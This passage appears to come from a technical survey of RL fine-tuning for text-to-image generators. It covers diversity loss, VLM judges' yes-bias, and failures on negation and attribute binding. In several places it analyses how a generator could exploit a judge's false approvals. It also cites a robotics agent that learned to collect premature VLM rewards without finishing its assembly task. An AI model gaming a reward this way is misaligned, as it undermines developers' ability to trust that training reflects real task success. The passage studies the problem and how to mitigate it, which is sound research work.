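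The reason lies in how training adds randomness to these generators. At each step, the generator predicts an average next picture $\mu_\theta$, and the algorithm adds Gaussian noise of a preset strength. The entropy of such a step is

$$H_t = \frac{d}{2}\log\left(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values that make up the half-finished picture, $\sigma_t$ the noise strength and $\Delta t$ the step length. The generator's parameters $\theta$ don't appear in the formula. Training changes where each step leads and leaves the amount of noise around it alone.

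A one-number "picture" shows what this measure misses. Its variance has two parts, the noise in the step and the variation between the averages that different starting points lead to:

$$\text{Var}(x_{t-1}) = \sigma_t^2\,\Delta t + \text{Var}\left(\mu_\theta(x_t)\right)$$

Suppose the preset noise in a step has variance 1. Before training, half of the starting points lead to an average of −3 (a side view, say) and half to +3 (a front view), so the total variance is 1 + 9 = 10. If training sends all of them to +3, the total variance drops to 1, but the step's entropy stays the same because the noise is unchanged. Janus-Pro picks one token at a time and has no preset noise of this kind, so its entropy can fall during training, as a language model's does.

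Tan and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with PickScore as the reward and generated 100 pictures for each of 85 prompts. They used DINO to measure how far apart the pictures for each prompt were. They also computed the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of clearly different pictures among the 100.

| Training | PickScore | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
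| Flow-GRPO | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| Flow-GRPO with a bonus for policy entropy | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| With a small bonus for perceptual entropy | 0.240 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| With a larger bonus for perceptual entropy | 0.235 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

Ordinary training cut the number of clearly different pictures from about five to three. The bonus for policy entropy did not prevent this, as expected, because policy entropy is constant here and no change to the generator can raise it. A KL penalty preserved some of the variety but lost more than half of the gain in PickScore. A later section covers this trade-off.

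The replacement is perceptual entropy. After each step, the method decodes the half-finished picture with and without the added noise and passes both versions through an image encoder, in this case PickScore's own. The bonus increases with the distance between the two encodings, so it is larger for noise that changes the picture's content than for noise that changes only fine texture.

The larger bonus made the pictures more varied than those of the original generator. A small user study suggests that the generator did not achieve this by exploiting the diversity score, which is also a proxy. Twenty people compared sets of pictures from the new method and from plain Flow-GRPO, and 82% of their judgements rated the new method's set more diverse. On quality, 38% of judgements favoured the new method and 43% favoured Flow-GRPO.

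Tan and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward, but for that run they report only accuracy, which rose from 0.95 with plain Flow-GRPO to 0.97 with their bonus. The evidence on whether detector rewards reduce variety is therefore still limited to what Hong and colleagues saw in their samples.

### Paying for unusual pictures

Liu, Huang and colleagues found that variety depends mostly on the early steps of generation. They generated images that shared some of their steps before diverging, then used DreamSim, a model of human similarity judgements, to measure how alike the results were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. Those steps fix the layout and the main shapes, and the later ones fill in detail.

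The usual KL penalty is weakest in the early steps because its formula divides by the variance of the noise, which is largest at the start. Doubling the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma_t$, cuts the penalty for the same departure from the original generator to a quarter. DiverseGRPO therefore drops the division and sets the penalty to half the squared distance between the predictions of the original and trained generators. It applies this penalty only in the first four steps and does not penalize departures after that.

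It also changes the reward. The method groups the pictures for a prompt by their DreamSim distances and adds a bonus for belonging to a small group:

$$R_i = Q_i + \beta\sqrt{\frac{N}{n_k}}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the judge's score, $N$ is the number of pictures for the prompt, $n_k$ is the number in the same group as picture $i$, and $\beta$ is set to 0.7. If six of eight elephants face the viewer and two stand sideways, each front view gets a bonus of 0.81 and each side view gets 1.40. In one training run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the generator then produced more side views.

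Liu, Huang and colleagues tested this on two generators with PickScore and on one of them with another preference reward, HPSv3. The average DreamSim distance between pictures was 14% to 19% higher than with plain Flow-GRPO, and the quality scores were equal or slightly better. Variety still declined during training, but more slowly. The plain runs had no KL penalty, because a penalty slows the rise in quality too much for a fair comparison. The gain over a run with a penalty is probably smaller. Their comparison also lists no value for the untrained generators, so readers can't tell how much of the loss in variety the method prevents.

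With a detector or question-answering reward, the bonus might favor faulty images. In a group of eight, the image with the strangest fault may well be placed in a subgroup by itself, which gives it the highest possible bonus, 1.98. A preference model may lower that image's score enough to offset the bonus, but a detector that misses faults such as melted handles wouldn't. Nobody seems to have tried combining the bonus with either kind of reward.

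### A style copied from a critic

A visual habit can also spread through training without any score to exploit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, studied generators that learn from written corrections:

1. The generator draws one picture for a prompt such as "four brown monkeys".
2. A VLM, the critic, finds only three monkeys and writes a longer prompt that stresses the number. It has to add something, because the original prompt already says "four".
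3. A copy of the generator, the teacher, works from the longer prompt. The generator sees only the original prompt and learns to make the same denoising steps as the teacher.

This is self-distillation. By default, the critic tended to add scenery, such as a mossy log. To trace such additions, Li and colleagues instructed it to add warm sunset light to every rewritten prompt, without changing how it checked for errors. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Prompt match is a question-answering score from 0 to 100 on held-out prompts from GenEval 2.

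| What the generator learned from | Prompt match | Sunset light | Plain background |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 2.2% | 62.2% |
| The rewritten prompt | 19.4 | 83.0% | 11.5% |
| The rewritten prompt, contrasted with the error in the user's words | 16.9 | 99.5% | 6.0% |
| Hindsight Twins | 30.3 | 2.3% | 75.2% |

The generator inherited the sunsets from the examples it had to copy, so they are not reward hacking, although they look like a collapse into one style. A generator that hacks a reward produces many pictures and drifts towards whatever earns more. This one got no reward, and the critic's verdict only determined which pictures needed correcting. Prompt match also stayed the same or fell as sunsets became more common. A critic that judged monkeys more accurately would not have helped, as long as its rewritten prompts mentioned sunsets.

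Hindsight Twins, the repair by Li and colleagues, changes the example. The critic writes its long prompt with a gap, and the method fills the gap once with the correction ("four brown monkeys") and once with the error ("three brown monkeys"). The teacher predicts a denoising step for each version, and the generator learns only from the difference:

$$v^{*} = v(c) + \lambda\,w(\sigma)\left[v(r) - v(\tilde r)\right]$$

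In this formula, $v$ is the teacher's prediction, $c$ is the original prompt, $r$ is the corrected long prompt, and $\tilde r$ is the same long prompt with the error. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $w(\sigma)$ gives more weight to the noisy early steps. The log and the sunset are in both long prompts, so they cancel. When Li and colleagues added the critic's scenery back into the target, at a quarter of the correction's weight, 95.4% of the pictures had sunset light again.

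Hindsight Twins used no detector and no reward, yet it made backgrounds plainer than they were before training (last column of the table), while prompt match improved by more than half. Many of the prompts name only objects, so a plain background is a fair reading of them. But the critic still decided which pictures had failed, and it may have recognised the right number of monkeys more easily against an empty background.

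## What does a judge's tendency to answer yes do to training?

Some judges answer yes more often than the pictures warrant. The form of the questions makes this yes-bias easy to overlook. For the prompt "a dog left of a bench", a language model produces "is there a dog?", "is there a bench?" and "is the dog left of the bench?". Each question restates part of the prompt, so the right answer is always yes when the picture matches the prompt, and a judge that always answered yes would make no mistakes on such pictures.

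### How accurate is a judge that always answers yes?

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, compared several VLMs before choosing one as a training judge. They took 100 prompts from Arena, a website where people vote on generated pictures, and made one picture for each with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A language model split the prompts into 1,810 yes/no questions, and a human annotator answered them all. The annotator answered "yes" to 1,268, "no" to 505 and "irrelevant" to 37, so a program that always answered "yes" would agree with the annotator on 70% of the questions.

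| Judge | Accuracy | Surplus of yes answers | Share of wrong details it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 70% | 30 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | about 5 points below the next two | about 11 points | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.9% | at most 2 points | 81–85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.0% | at most 2 points | 81–85% |

The accuracy gap is only five points, but Qwen3-VL-32B approved about half of the details that the annotator rejected. Many of its extra yes answers were about small details, such as which of a Hindu god's eight arms held the sword, the conch or the bow. Ban, Xie and colleagues see a pattern in which less accurate judges lean towards yes, though it rests on three judges and one annotator. The less accurate judges are not always smaller, since Qwen3-VL-32B has more parameters than Qwen3.5-27B.

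This concern predates these models. In *What makes a good metric?*, Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024) audited TIFA, the scene-graph method of Cho and colleagues, and VPEval, which adds an object detector and a text reader to the question-answering model. In all three, the right answer was always yes or, for multiple-choice questions, the first option. They pointed out that a few lines of code printing that answer could replace the question-answering model and still score well. A fair baseline would therefore always give the most common answer rather than guess at random.

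Ross and colleagues also replaced the VQA model with a language model that never saw the pictures, and the scores fell only slightly. But when they kept the VQA model and paired the questions with random pictures, the scores fell sharply. So the VQA models used the pictures, at least enough for a complete mismatch to lower the scores.

Yes-bias shows most clearly on finer distinctions. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on benchmarks in which yes is the right answer exactly half the time:

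| Benchmark | What the model has to tell apart | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | captions with the same words in a different order | 95.4% |
| SugarCrepe | captions with one small change | 92.0% |
| NaturalBench | pictures with small differences | 85.7% |
| POPE, hardest part | objects that are there from absent ones that would fit the scene | 57.9% |
| POPE, easiest part | objects that are there from randomly chosen absent ones | 49.7% |
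| MME | mostly known artworks, landmarks, films and scenes | 42.3% |

On Winoground, the model answered 53.4% of single questions correctly, but it got both questions in a pair right only 7.4% of the time. A judge that always answers yes would score 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs, so a bias toward yes that is hard to see in single-question accuracy is clear from accuracy on pairs.

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and current judges are much better, but Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) found in *VAPR* that Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL also favoured yes on NaturalBench. Group-relative training probably makes this bias more of a problem, because it compares pictures made for the same prompt, and these often differ only in details.

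### Which part of the bias reaches the generator?

A high yes-rate alone doesn't harm training. Suppose the judge's reward for picture $i$ is the reward it deserves, $s_i$, plus a bias $b_i$. The advantage is then

$$A_i = \frac{(s_i - \bar s) + (b_i - \bar b)}{\text{std}(s + b)}$$

where a bar marks the group's mean. If the bias is the same for every picture, $b_i - \bar b$ is zero, the standard deviation doesn't change either, and the advantages are exactly what an unbiased judge would give.

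In the extreme case, a judge answers yes to "is the dog left of the bench?" for every picture. The question then adds the same amount to every reward, so it doesn't affect which pictures training favors. The generator has no incentive to fake the dog's position or to correct it, and the position can drift in any direction as training changes other things.

False approvals that fall on wrong pictures at random mainly make training slower and noisier. If every wrong picture has the same 20% chance of a yes, individual updates will sometimes reinforce wrong pictures, but on average no kind of wrong picture earns more reward than another, and correct pictures still earn the most.

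The generator can exploit the bias only if the judge answers yes to some kinds of wrong picture more often than others. Suppose that in a group of eight pictures for the prompt "a dog left of a bench", two are correct, two show the dog sitting on the bench, and four have no dog. The judge answers yes to the two with the dog on the bench.

| Pictures | Advantage, accurate judge | Advantage, 0.2 added to every reward | Advantage, dog on the bench accepted |
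|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| 2 with the dog on the bench | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| 4 without a dog | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

With the faulty judge, wrongly approved pictures get the same advantage as correct ones, and half of the total positive advantage goes to pictures of dogs on benches. If these are easier to draw than dogs beside benches, their share will grow.

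A bias can also start out uniform inside the judge and become uneven on the way to the reward. A VLM's preference for yes over no can be written as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Suppose three pictures have log-odds of 3 (correct), −1 (dog on the bench) and −4 (no dog), and the judge's bias adds 2 to each. The dog on the bench now has log-odds of 1, which turns its no into a yes. How much this matters depends on what the developer uses as the reward:

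| Reward | Advantage of the dog on the bench, no bias | Same, with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Probability of yes | −0.37 | +0.32 |
| Log-odds | −0.12 | −0.12 |

With yes/no answers, the near miss ties with the correct picture. With probabilities, the correct picture stays ahead (0.99 against 0.73), but the near miss still gets a positive advantage because probabilities bunch together near 1. Only log-odds completely cancel the judge's bias toward yes.

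False approvals also make up a larger share of a judge's yes answers on hard prompts, where the generator gets fewer details right. The table shows how the share of yes answers that are correct changes with how often the generator gets a detail right. The biased judge has the error rates of Qwen3-VL-32B, which approved 99% of correct details and 51% of wrong ones. The better judge approves 96% of correct details and 15% of wrong ones, which roughly fits the accuracy of the other two judges.

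| Generator gets the detail right | Right yes answers, biased judge | Right yes answers, better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 82% | 94% |
| 25% of the time | 39% | 68% |
| 10% of the time | 18% | 42% |

This assumes that the error rates stay the same as details get harder, which is probably too kind to both judges.

### Do false approvals depend on the picture?

The best evidence that they do comes from selection, not training. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways of getting a correct picture from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first drew 16 pictures and kept the one to which a VLM, InternVL3.5-8B, gave the highest probability of yes. The second took a single picture from a version of the generator trained with Flow-GRPO on the GenEval detector reward. People labelled the results for 398 prompts, and a different VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged the same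 pictures.

| | Picked from 16 by a VLM | One picture from the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to people | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Correct, according to Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| Correct pictures that Qwen3-VL-8B approved | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Wrong pictures that Qwen3-VL-8B approved | 34.7% | 18.8% |

The last row shows that the judge's false approvals were not spread evenly. It approved wrong pictures almost twice as often when another VLM had picked them, and this hid the lead that the trained generator had when people judged the pictures. In one example, the judge wrongly approved a picture of a mouse lying in a bowl. Bhatnagar's explanation is that the picker had already preferred each picture to 15 others, so the remaining mistakes were of the kind VLMs overlook. Two other VLM judges, one from another model family and one four times as large, made the same mistakes.

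The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the wrong pictures came from different generators and may differ in other ways. The samples are also small, with about 118 wrong pictures in one column and 96 in the other. But if choosing the best of 16 already concentrates the errors that VLMs share, thousands of training updates towards a yes from a VLM could well do the same.

No published experiment seems to have shown that yes-bias caused an exploit in a trained image generator. Ban, Xie and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B for their training runs, so those runs offer no comparison with a judge that leans towards yes. While working on their October 2026 recipe, Ban and colleagues found that some reward models encourage unrequested garbled text. They also saw a drift towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. They don't trace either fault to excess yes answers. The clock with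 "4:45" on its face earned an undeserved yes, but the written time explains that answer better than yes-bias does.

The closest case in a trained system comes from robotics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained on an assembly task, whose only reward was a 1 or 0 from a VLM judging its progress. The VLM often gave a 1 before the task was complete, and the agent learned to collect these rewards without ever finishing the assembly. False approvals can therefore train a policy to fail, though this case doesn't show whether the VLM was biased towards yes or misread the scene.

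A direct test for image generators would need two training runs with the same judge, one using its raw answers as the reward and the other using answers corrected for yes-bias. People would label pictures from several points in each run as right or wrong. If the generator were exploiting the bias, the judge would approve a growing share of the wrong pictures in the uncorrected run but not in the corrected one.

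### What happens when every answer is the same?

As in the handbag example, a group with equal scores teaches the generator nothing, and a judge that leans towards yes produces more such groups. With a single yes/no question and a probability $y$ of a yes for each picture, the chance that all eight answers agree is

$$P(\text{all equal}) = y^8 + (1-y)^8$$

If 70% of the pictures are right and the judge makes no mistakes, this happens in 6% of groups. With Qwen3-VL-32B's error rates, the judge would answer yes to 85% of the pictures, and 26% of groups would be wasted. The problem is smaller with checklists, because pictures rarely tie on all 18 questions, but a single overall score is vulnerable.

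Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, compared a coarse score with a continuous one. They trained the generator Z-Image twice with the same VLM, which happened to be Qwen3-VL-32B. In one run, the VLM wrote out a score for how well each picture matched its prompt. In the other, it wrote nothing. The researchers gave it the picture and the request "Describe this image in detail", and measured how much probability it assigned to the original prompt as the answer:

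$$R = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|} \log p(c_t \mid c_{<t}, x, q)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $|c|$ its length in tokens, $c_t$ its $t$-th token, $x$ the picture and $q$ the request. If the picture shows a brown dog, "brown" becomes more probable where it appears in the prompt. Words that are predictable without the picture add about the same amount to every reward in the group, so their contribution cancels, as a constant yes-bias does.

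| Test | Before training | Written score | Prompt likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| GenEval, attribute binding | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| DPG-Bench (long prompts) | 86.90 | 86.86 | 87.92 |
| TIIFBench, short prompts | 84.91 | 82.40 | 88.50 |
| TIIFBench, long prompts | 83.16 | 84.64 | 88.94 |

In comparisons on 2,000 detailed prompts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the generator trained on prompt likelihood beat the original in 61.5% of cases and lost in 34.7%, a net gain of 26.8 points. The generator trained on written scores won 28.0% of its comparisons against the original and lost 31.3%, a net loss of 3.3 points. The remaining 40.8% were ties.

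Liu, He and colleagues blame the coarse scores, saying that the VLM often gave every picture in a group the same score. This is plausible, but they don't report how often it happened, and the 40.8% is the rate of ties between finished pictures from two generators, not between rewards. Written scores also vary randomly between attempts, which adds noise. Qwen3-VL-32B had also written the training prompts, in response to the same request to describe an image, which may have made the prompts' likelihood an unusually good reward.

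If yes-bias played any part in the failed run, it seems to have kept the generator from learning rather than given it a flaw to exploit. The generator hardly changed when trained with the judge that leaned furthest towards yes in the test by Ban, Xie and colleagues. But the two studies asked the judge different questions, so the connection is only suggestive.

### Can better questions offset the bias?

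One remedy is to ask each question twice, once so that agreeing favours the picture and once so that agreeing counts against it. Han, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *EvalMuse-40K*, tested this as a way of scoring pictures. Their method gives the VLM the prompt and asks whether the right answer to, say, "is the dog left of the bench?" is yes. It then asks whether the right answer is no. With $P_T$ for the probability that the VLM agrees with the answer the prompt requires, and $P_F$ for the probability that it agrees with the opposite, the score is

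$$S = \frac{P_T + 1 - P_F}{2}$$

Suppose an unbiased VLM would give $P_T = p$ and $P_F = 1 - p$, and yes-bias adds $b$ to both. The two $b$'s cancel, so $S = p$. Unlike subtracting the group mean, this works even if $b$ differs from picture to picture, because both questions are about the same picture. If the bias affects both questions equally, this removes the part of it that a generator could exploit.

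| Picture | $P_T$ | $P_F$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog left of the bench | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Dog on the bench, judge unsure and inclined to agree | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Dog on the bench, judge misreads the position | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In this made-up example, the paired score shows when the judge is unsure. It doesn't detect the misreading in the last row, where the judge's answers are consistent but wrong.

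With Qwen2-VL as the judge, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.541 for the positive question alone, 0.556 for the negative question alone and 0.575 for both together. The improvement is modest, and part of it may come from averaging two noisy answers. Han and colleagues tested the combined score as a metric, not as a reward. It doubles the number of VLM calls and depends on the judge handling the negative question properly.

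Answer probabilities need no extra calls. They break ties, and a uniform bias doesn't change how they rank the pictures. But they don't correct errors that depend on the picture. The picker in Bhatnagar's experiment used the probability of yes, and other VLMs went on to approve its mistakes. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also magnify tiny differences in probability, as happened with the nearly equal VQAScores earlier.

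Ross and colleagues suggested adding questions whose right answer is no. In a test of judges, these questions immediately expose a judge that always answers yes. In a reward, a picture that attracts undeserved yes answers would score higher on the ordinary questions but lower on the new ones. The false details in the new questions have to be close to the truth, however. "Is there an elephant?" is easy to reject, and the POPE results suggest that judges show little bias on such questions. "Is the dog on the bench?" would be a more useful question for a prompt that puts the dog elsewhere, but someone has to anticipate that mistake.

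Developers can also change the judge. In the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5's layers, Chan and colleagues shifted attention away from the tokens before the picture, such as the system message, and towards the picture and the question. This cut yes answers on Winoground from 95.4% to 75.4% and raised accuracy on pairs from 7.4% to 19.5%, but accuracy on MME fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. Wadhawan and colleagues trained VLMs on correct answers paired with nearly identical wrong ones, with equal numbers of yes and no among the yes/no questions. This reduced the bias towards yes on NaturalBench and produced a tendency to answer no, most clearly in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA.

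A judge that tends to answer no rewards fewer wrong pictures, but it can also keep the generator from learning on hard prompts. If only one picture in a group of eight is correct and the judge rejects all eight, every reward is zero and the generator learns nothing from the correct one.

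## Do judges understand negation and which attribute belongs to which object?

A judge with no bias towards answering yes can still misread a question. Judges have particular trouble with negation, as in "a table with no cups", and with wording that ties a property to one object, as in "a red cube and a blue ball". A judge that only matches words to things in the picture will accept a table full of cups for the first prompt and a blue cube beside a red ball for the second.

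### Where "no cups" gets lost

A prompt's request to leave something out can be lost before the judge sees the picture, when a language model turns the prompt into questions. For this step of their training reward, Ban, Xie and colleagues instruct the language model to ask whether each key object exists and then ask about its attributes and relations. Only a "yes" answer earns credit, and the published instructions contain no rule for things the prompt forbids.

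The language model therefore has to choose how to handle the cups. It could ignore them, ask whether there are any, or ask whether the table is free of them. The table below shows how each choice affects the reward if the only other question is "Is there a table?"

| Question about the cups | Answer that earns credit | Reward, no cups | Reward, three cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 1 |
| "Are there cups?" | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
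| "Is the table free of cups?" | yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same question, judge overlooks "free of" | yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Are there cups?" | no | 1 | 0.5 |

Without a question about cups, the reward does nothing to discourage them. Crediting a yes to "Are there cups?" is worse because it reverses the reward. If six of eight pictures in a group have cups, those six get an advantage of +0.58 and the two correct pictures without cups get −1.73, so training teaches the generator to put cups on the table.

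Such groups are realistic, because generators often draw what a prompt excludes. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) paired prompts such as "a desk with a lamp" and "a desk without a lamp" and measured how strongly the lamp appeared in each picture. Across six generators, the excluded thing was clearly present under both prompts in 8% to 19% of pairs, and only partly suppressed in another 9% to 25%. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven generators on prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Average accuracy on a single colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the prompt negated it.

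### Matching the word and missing the "no"

Even a well-written question fails if the judge responds to "cups" and overlooks "free of". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, the best-known test of this error, with 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical scans. For each picture, the researchers listed things that were present and things that were absent but would have fitted the scene. One task was to find the right picture for a caption that also mentions something absent. The other was to choose the right description from four, such as "This image includes a table but not a cup."

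On the multiple-choice task, most of the models tested (CLIP and its relatives) did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. On one set of photographs, CLIP got 82% of the questions right when the correct description stated what was present, but only 3% when it stated what was absent.

CLIP's score of 3% is far below chance, so its errors were systematic. It typically picked a sentence that denied something visible. For a picture of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" contains the word "dog", so it lies close to the picture in CLIP's internal representation. Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. Unlike yes-bias, it doesn't require a yes/no question, since it comes from ignoring the negation. Models with up to seven times as many parameters did no better. Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in Negation Understanding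 Across Languages in Vision-Language Models*, translated part of the benchmark into six other languages, and CLIP's accuracy ranged from 39.3% in English to 11.8% in Tagalog.

One explanation is that negation is rare in the training data, because people seldom mention what isn't in a photograph when they caption it. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a finding that only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large collection used to train such models, contain a negation word.

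These results matter for preference rewards because PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Elfatairy and colleagues compared six similarity and preference scores with human labels of generated pictures. The rank correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.49 on prompts with one positive statement. On prompts with one negated statement, they ranged from −0.22 to 0.21, so such a reward gives a developer almost no help in enforcing "no cups".

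### Do question-answering models do better?

A VLM that produces text might be expected to handle negation, because it has a full language model behind its image encoder. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of these models. GPT-4o negated questions from existing datasets, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" Each question had two options, the original right answer and a wrong one, and the wrong one became correct after negation. The researchers checked 100 of the 7,379 resulting questions and found 97 sound.

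Negating the questions lowered accuracy by 29.7 percentage points on average. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, dropped from 92.2% to 72.7%, while people scored 89% on a sample. Zhang, Su and colleagues also saw a hint of a U-shaped relation between model size and accuracy. Within some model families, accuracy on negated questions fell as the models grew and recovered only in the largest.

Their explanation combines two abilities, and a small formula makes it concrete. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy on the original two-option questions and $n$ the share of questions in which it takes the negation into account. When it ignores the negation, it is right only if it would have got the original question wrong. So its accuracy on negated questions is

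$$a_{\text{neg}} = n\,a + (1-n)(1-a)$$

| Model | $a$ | $n$ | $a_{\text{neg}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Large | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The medium model handles negation slightly better than the small one but scores worse, because when it ignores the negation, it is better at answering the question that remains, which gives the wrong answer to the original. The values for the large model roughly match Qwen2-VL-72B, which ignored the negation about 23% of the time if this explanation is right. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) likewise describes VLMs that answer as if the negation weren't there. For a developer, this means a bigger judge isn't necessarily safer on negated questions.

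But nobody would use a question as odd as "Who did not write this book?" in a reward. The test by Elfatairy and colleagues is much closer to real use, and it includes newer models. Three people labelled each of 600 generated pictures, and eight VLM judges answered questions about them. For "a non-wooden bench", the judge was asked either "Is the bench wooden?", where "no" means the picture fits the description, or "Is the bench non-wooden?", where "yes" does. The table gives the judges' agreement with people on whole pictures (Cohen's kappa) and the share of forbidden attributes and relations they missed.

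| Judge | Kappa, positive wording | Kappa, negated wording | Violations approved, positive wording | Violations approved, negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.74 | 0.67 | 20% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.54 | 16% | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.70 | 0.53 | 12% | 57% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 13% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.53 | 0.44 | 49% | 4% |

Rewording the question about the same picture quadrupled Qwen3-VL-8B's false approvals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead erred toward false rejections. It mostly gave the same answer to both wordings, and under the negated wording it rejected 74% of the statements that people considered satisfied.

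The prompts in this benchmark negate attributes and relations but always require the named objects to be present, so its results don't apply directly to prompts that exclude an object, such as cups. Annotators also agreed less on negated statements. Still, asking "Are there cups?" and giving credit for a "no" is fairly clearly the better approach. Gautam and colleagues similarly ask their scoring models only about positive descriptions, such as "lit lamp" when the prompt calls for an unlit one.

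A detector doesn't need to understand the phrase "no cups", since it can search for cups and report none. But *Know "No" Better* (2025) notes that object detectors are insufficient for negated actions and attributes, such as a dog that isn't running. Missing a cup also lowers the generator's reward when the prompt asks for one, but raises it when the prompt forbids cups. Small, faint or half-hidden cups that the detector misses would then earn the same reward as an empty table.

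### Swapped colours

For "a red cube and a blue ball", suppose the generator draws a blue cube and a red ball. A careless question list would look for the four content words one at a time:

| Separate questions | Answer | Questions that bind | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there anything red? | yes | Is there a cube? | yes |
| Is there anything blue? | yes | Is the cube red? | no |
| Is there a cube? | yes | Is there a ball? | yes |
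| Is there a ball? | yes | Is the ball blue? | no |
| **Score** | **4/4** | **Score** | **2/4** |

All eight answers are correct, but the swapped picture still gets full marks on the separate questions. The question has to specify which attribute belongs to which object, because even a perfectly accurate judge can't supply that information if the question leaves it out. "Is the cube red?" works as long as there is only one cube. If the prompt is "a red cube on top of a blue cube", the question doesn't identify which cube it means, much as "is the someone happy?" failed for the prompt with two people.

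When a reward scores the whole prompt at once, the judge has to match each attribute to its object, and CLIP-style models do this poorly. *Know-Thy-Not* cites the ARO benchmark, which showed that CLIP treats captions much like a bag of words, largely ignoring word order. In an example from Lin and colleagues, such models confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse".

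Each Winoground item has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words. The image score is the share of items for which the judge scores the matching picture higher under both captions. This is the score that matters for training, where the prompt stays fixed and the judge compares pictures.

| Score | Right picture wins under both captions |
|---|---|
| People | 88.5% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% |
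| PickScore | 12.5% |
| CLIPScore | 11.5% |
| HPSv2 | 7.8% |

The models can do worse than guessing when they barely distinguish the two captions. The same picture will then usually score higher under both, and one of those two results must be wrong. With the cube and the ball, such a reward would favour the more attractive picture, regardless of which object is red.

### Do newer VLMs keep attributes apart?

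They do much better, but they still make mistakes of this kind. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 photographs of groups of three to six similar things, such as a row of parked cars, and asked 9,580 questions about them. Some questions were about the colour of the leftmost car, some about the position of the red one, and some about whether the middle car was red. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a mix-up if it was true of another object in the group.

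| Model | Correct | Mix-ups, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% |

These rates probably overstate the problem a little. When the question asks where the red car is, nearly every wrong position belongs to another car, so an ordinary location error also counts as a mix-up. Xu and colleagues stress that about 80% of the mix-ups involved an immediate neighbour. But most groups have only three members, and given the mix of group sizes, random confusion would produce about 60%, so the excess over chance is only about 20 percentage points. A cube and a ball should also be harder to confuse than two cars.

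Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause inside the models. They gave VLMs a classic psychology task, finding a green T among green Ls and red Ts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents objects largely as combinations of reusable features, so its representation of a green T overlaps with those of a green L and a red T. Its attention went mainly to distractors that shared a colour or a shape with the target. Earlier, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, had traced binding errors to failures in how VLMs use positions to tell objects apart.

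If judges work this way, the swapped picture is about the worst case for them. When the question is "Is the cube red?", the swapped picture contains a cube and something red, but they are different objects. A picture of a blue cube beside a green ball contains no red and should be easier to reject. False approvals would then be concentrated on swapped pictures, and a generator can exploit that pattern. None of these studies compared false approval rates for the two kinds of picture in training rewards.

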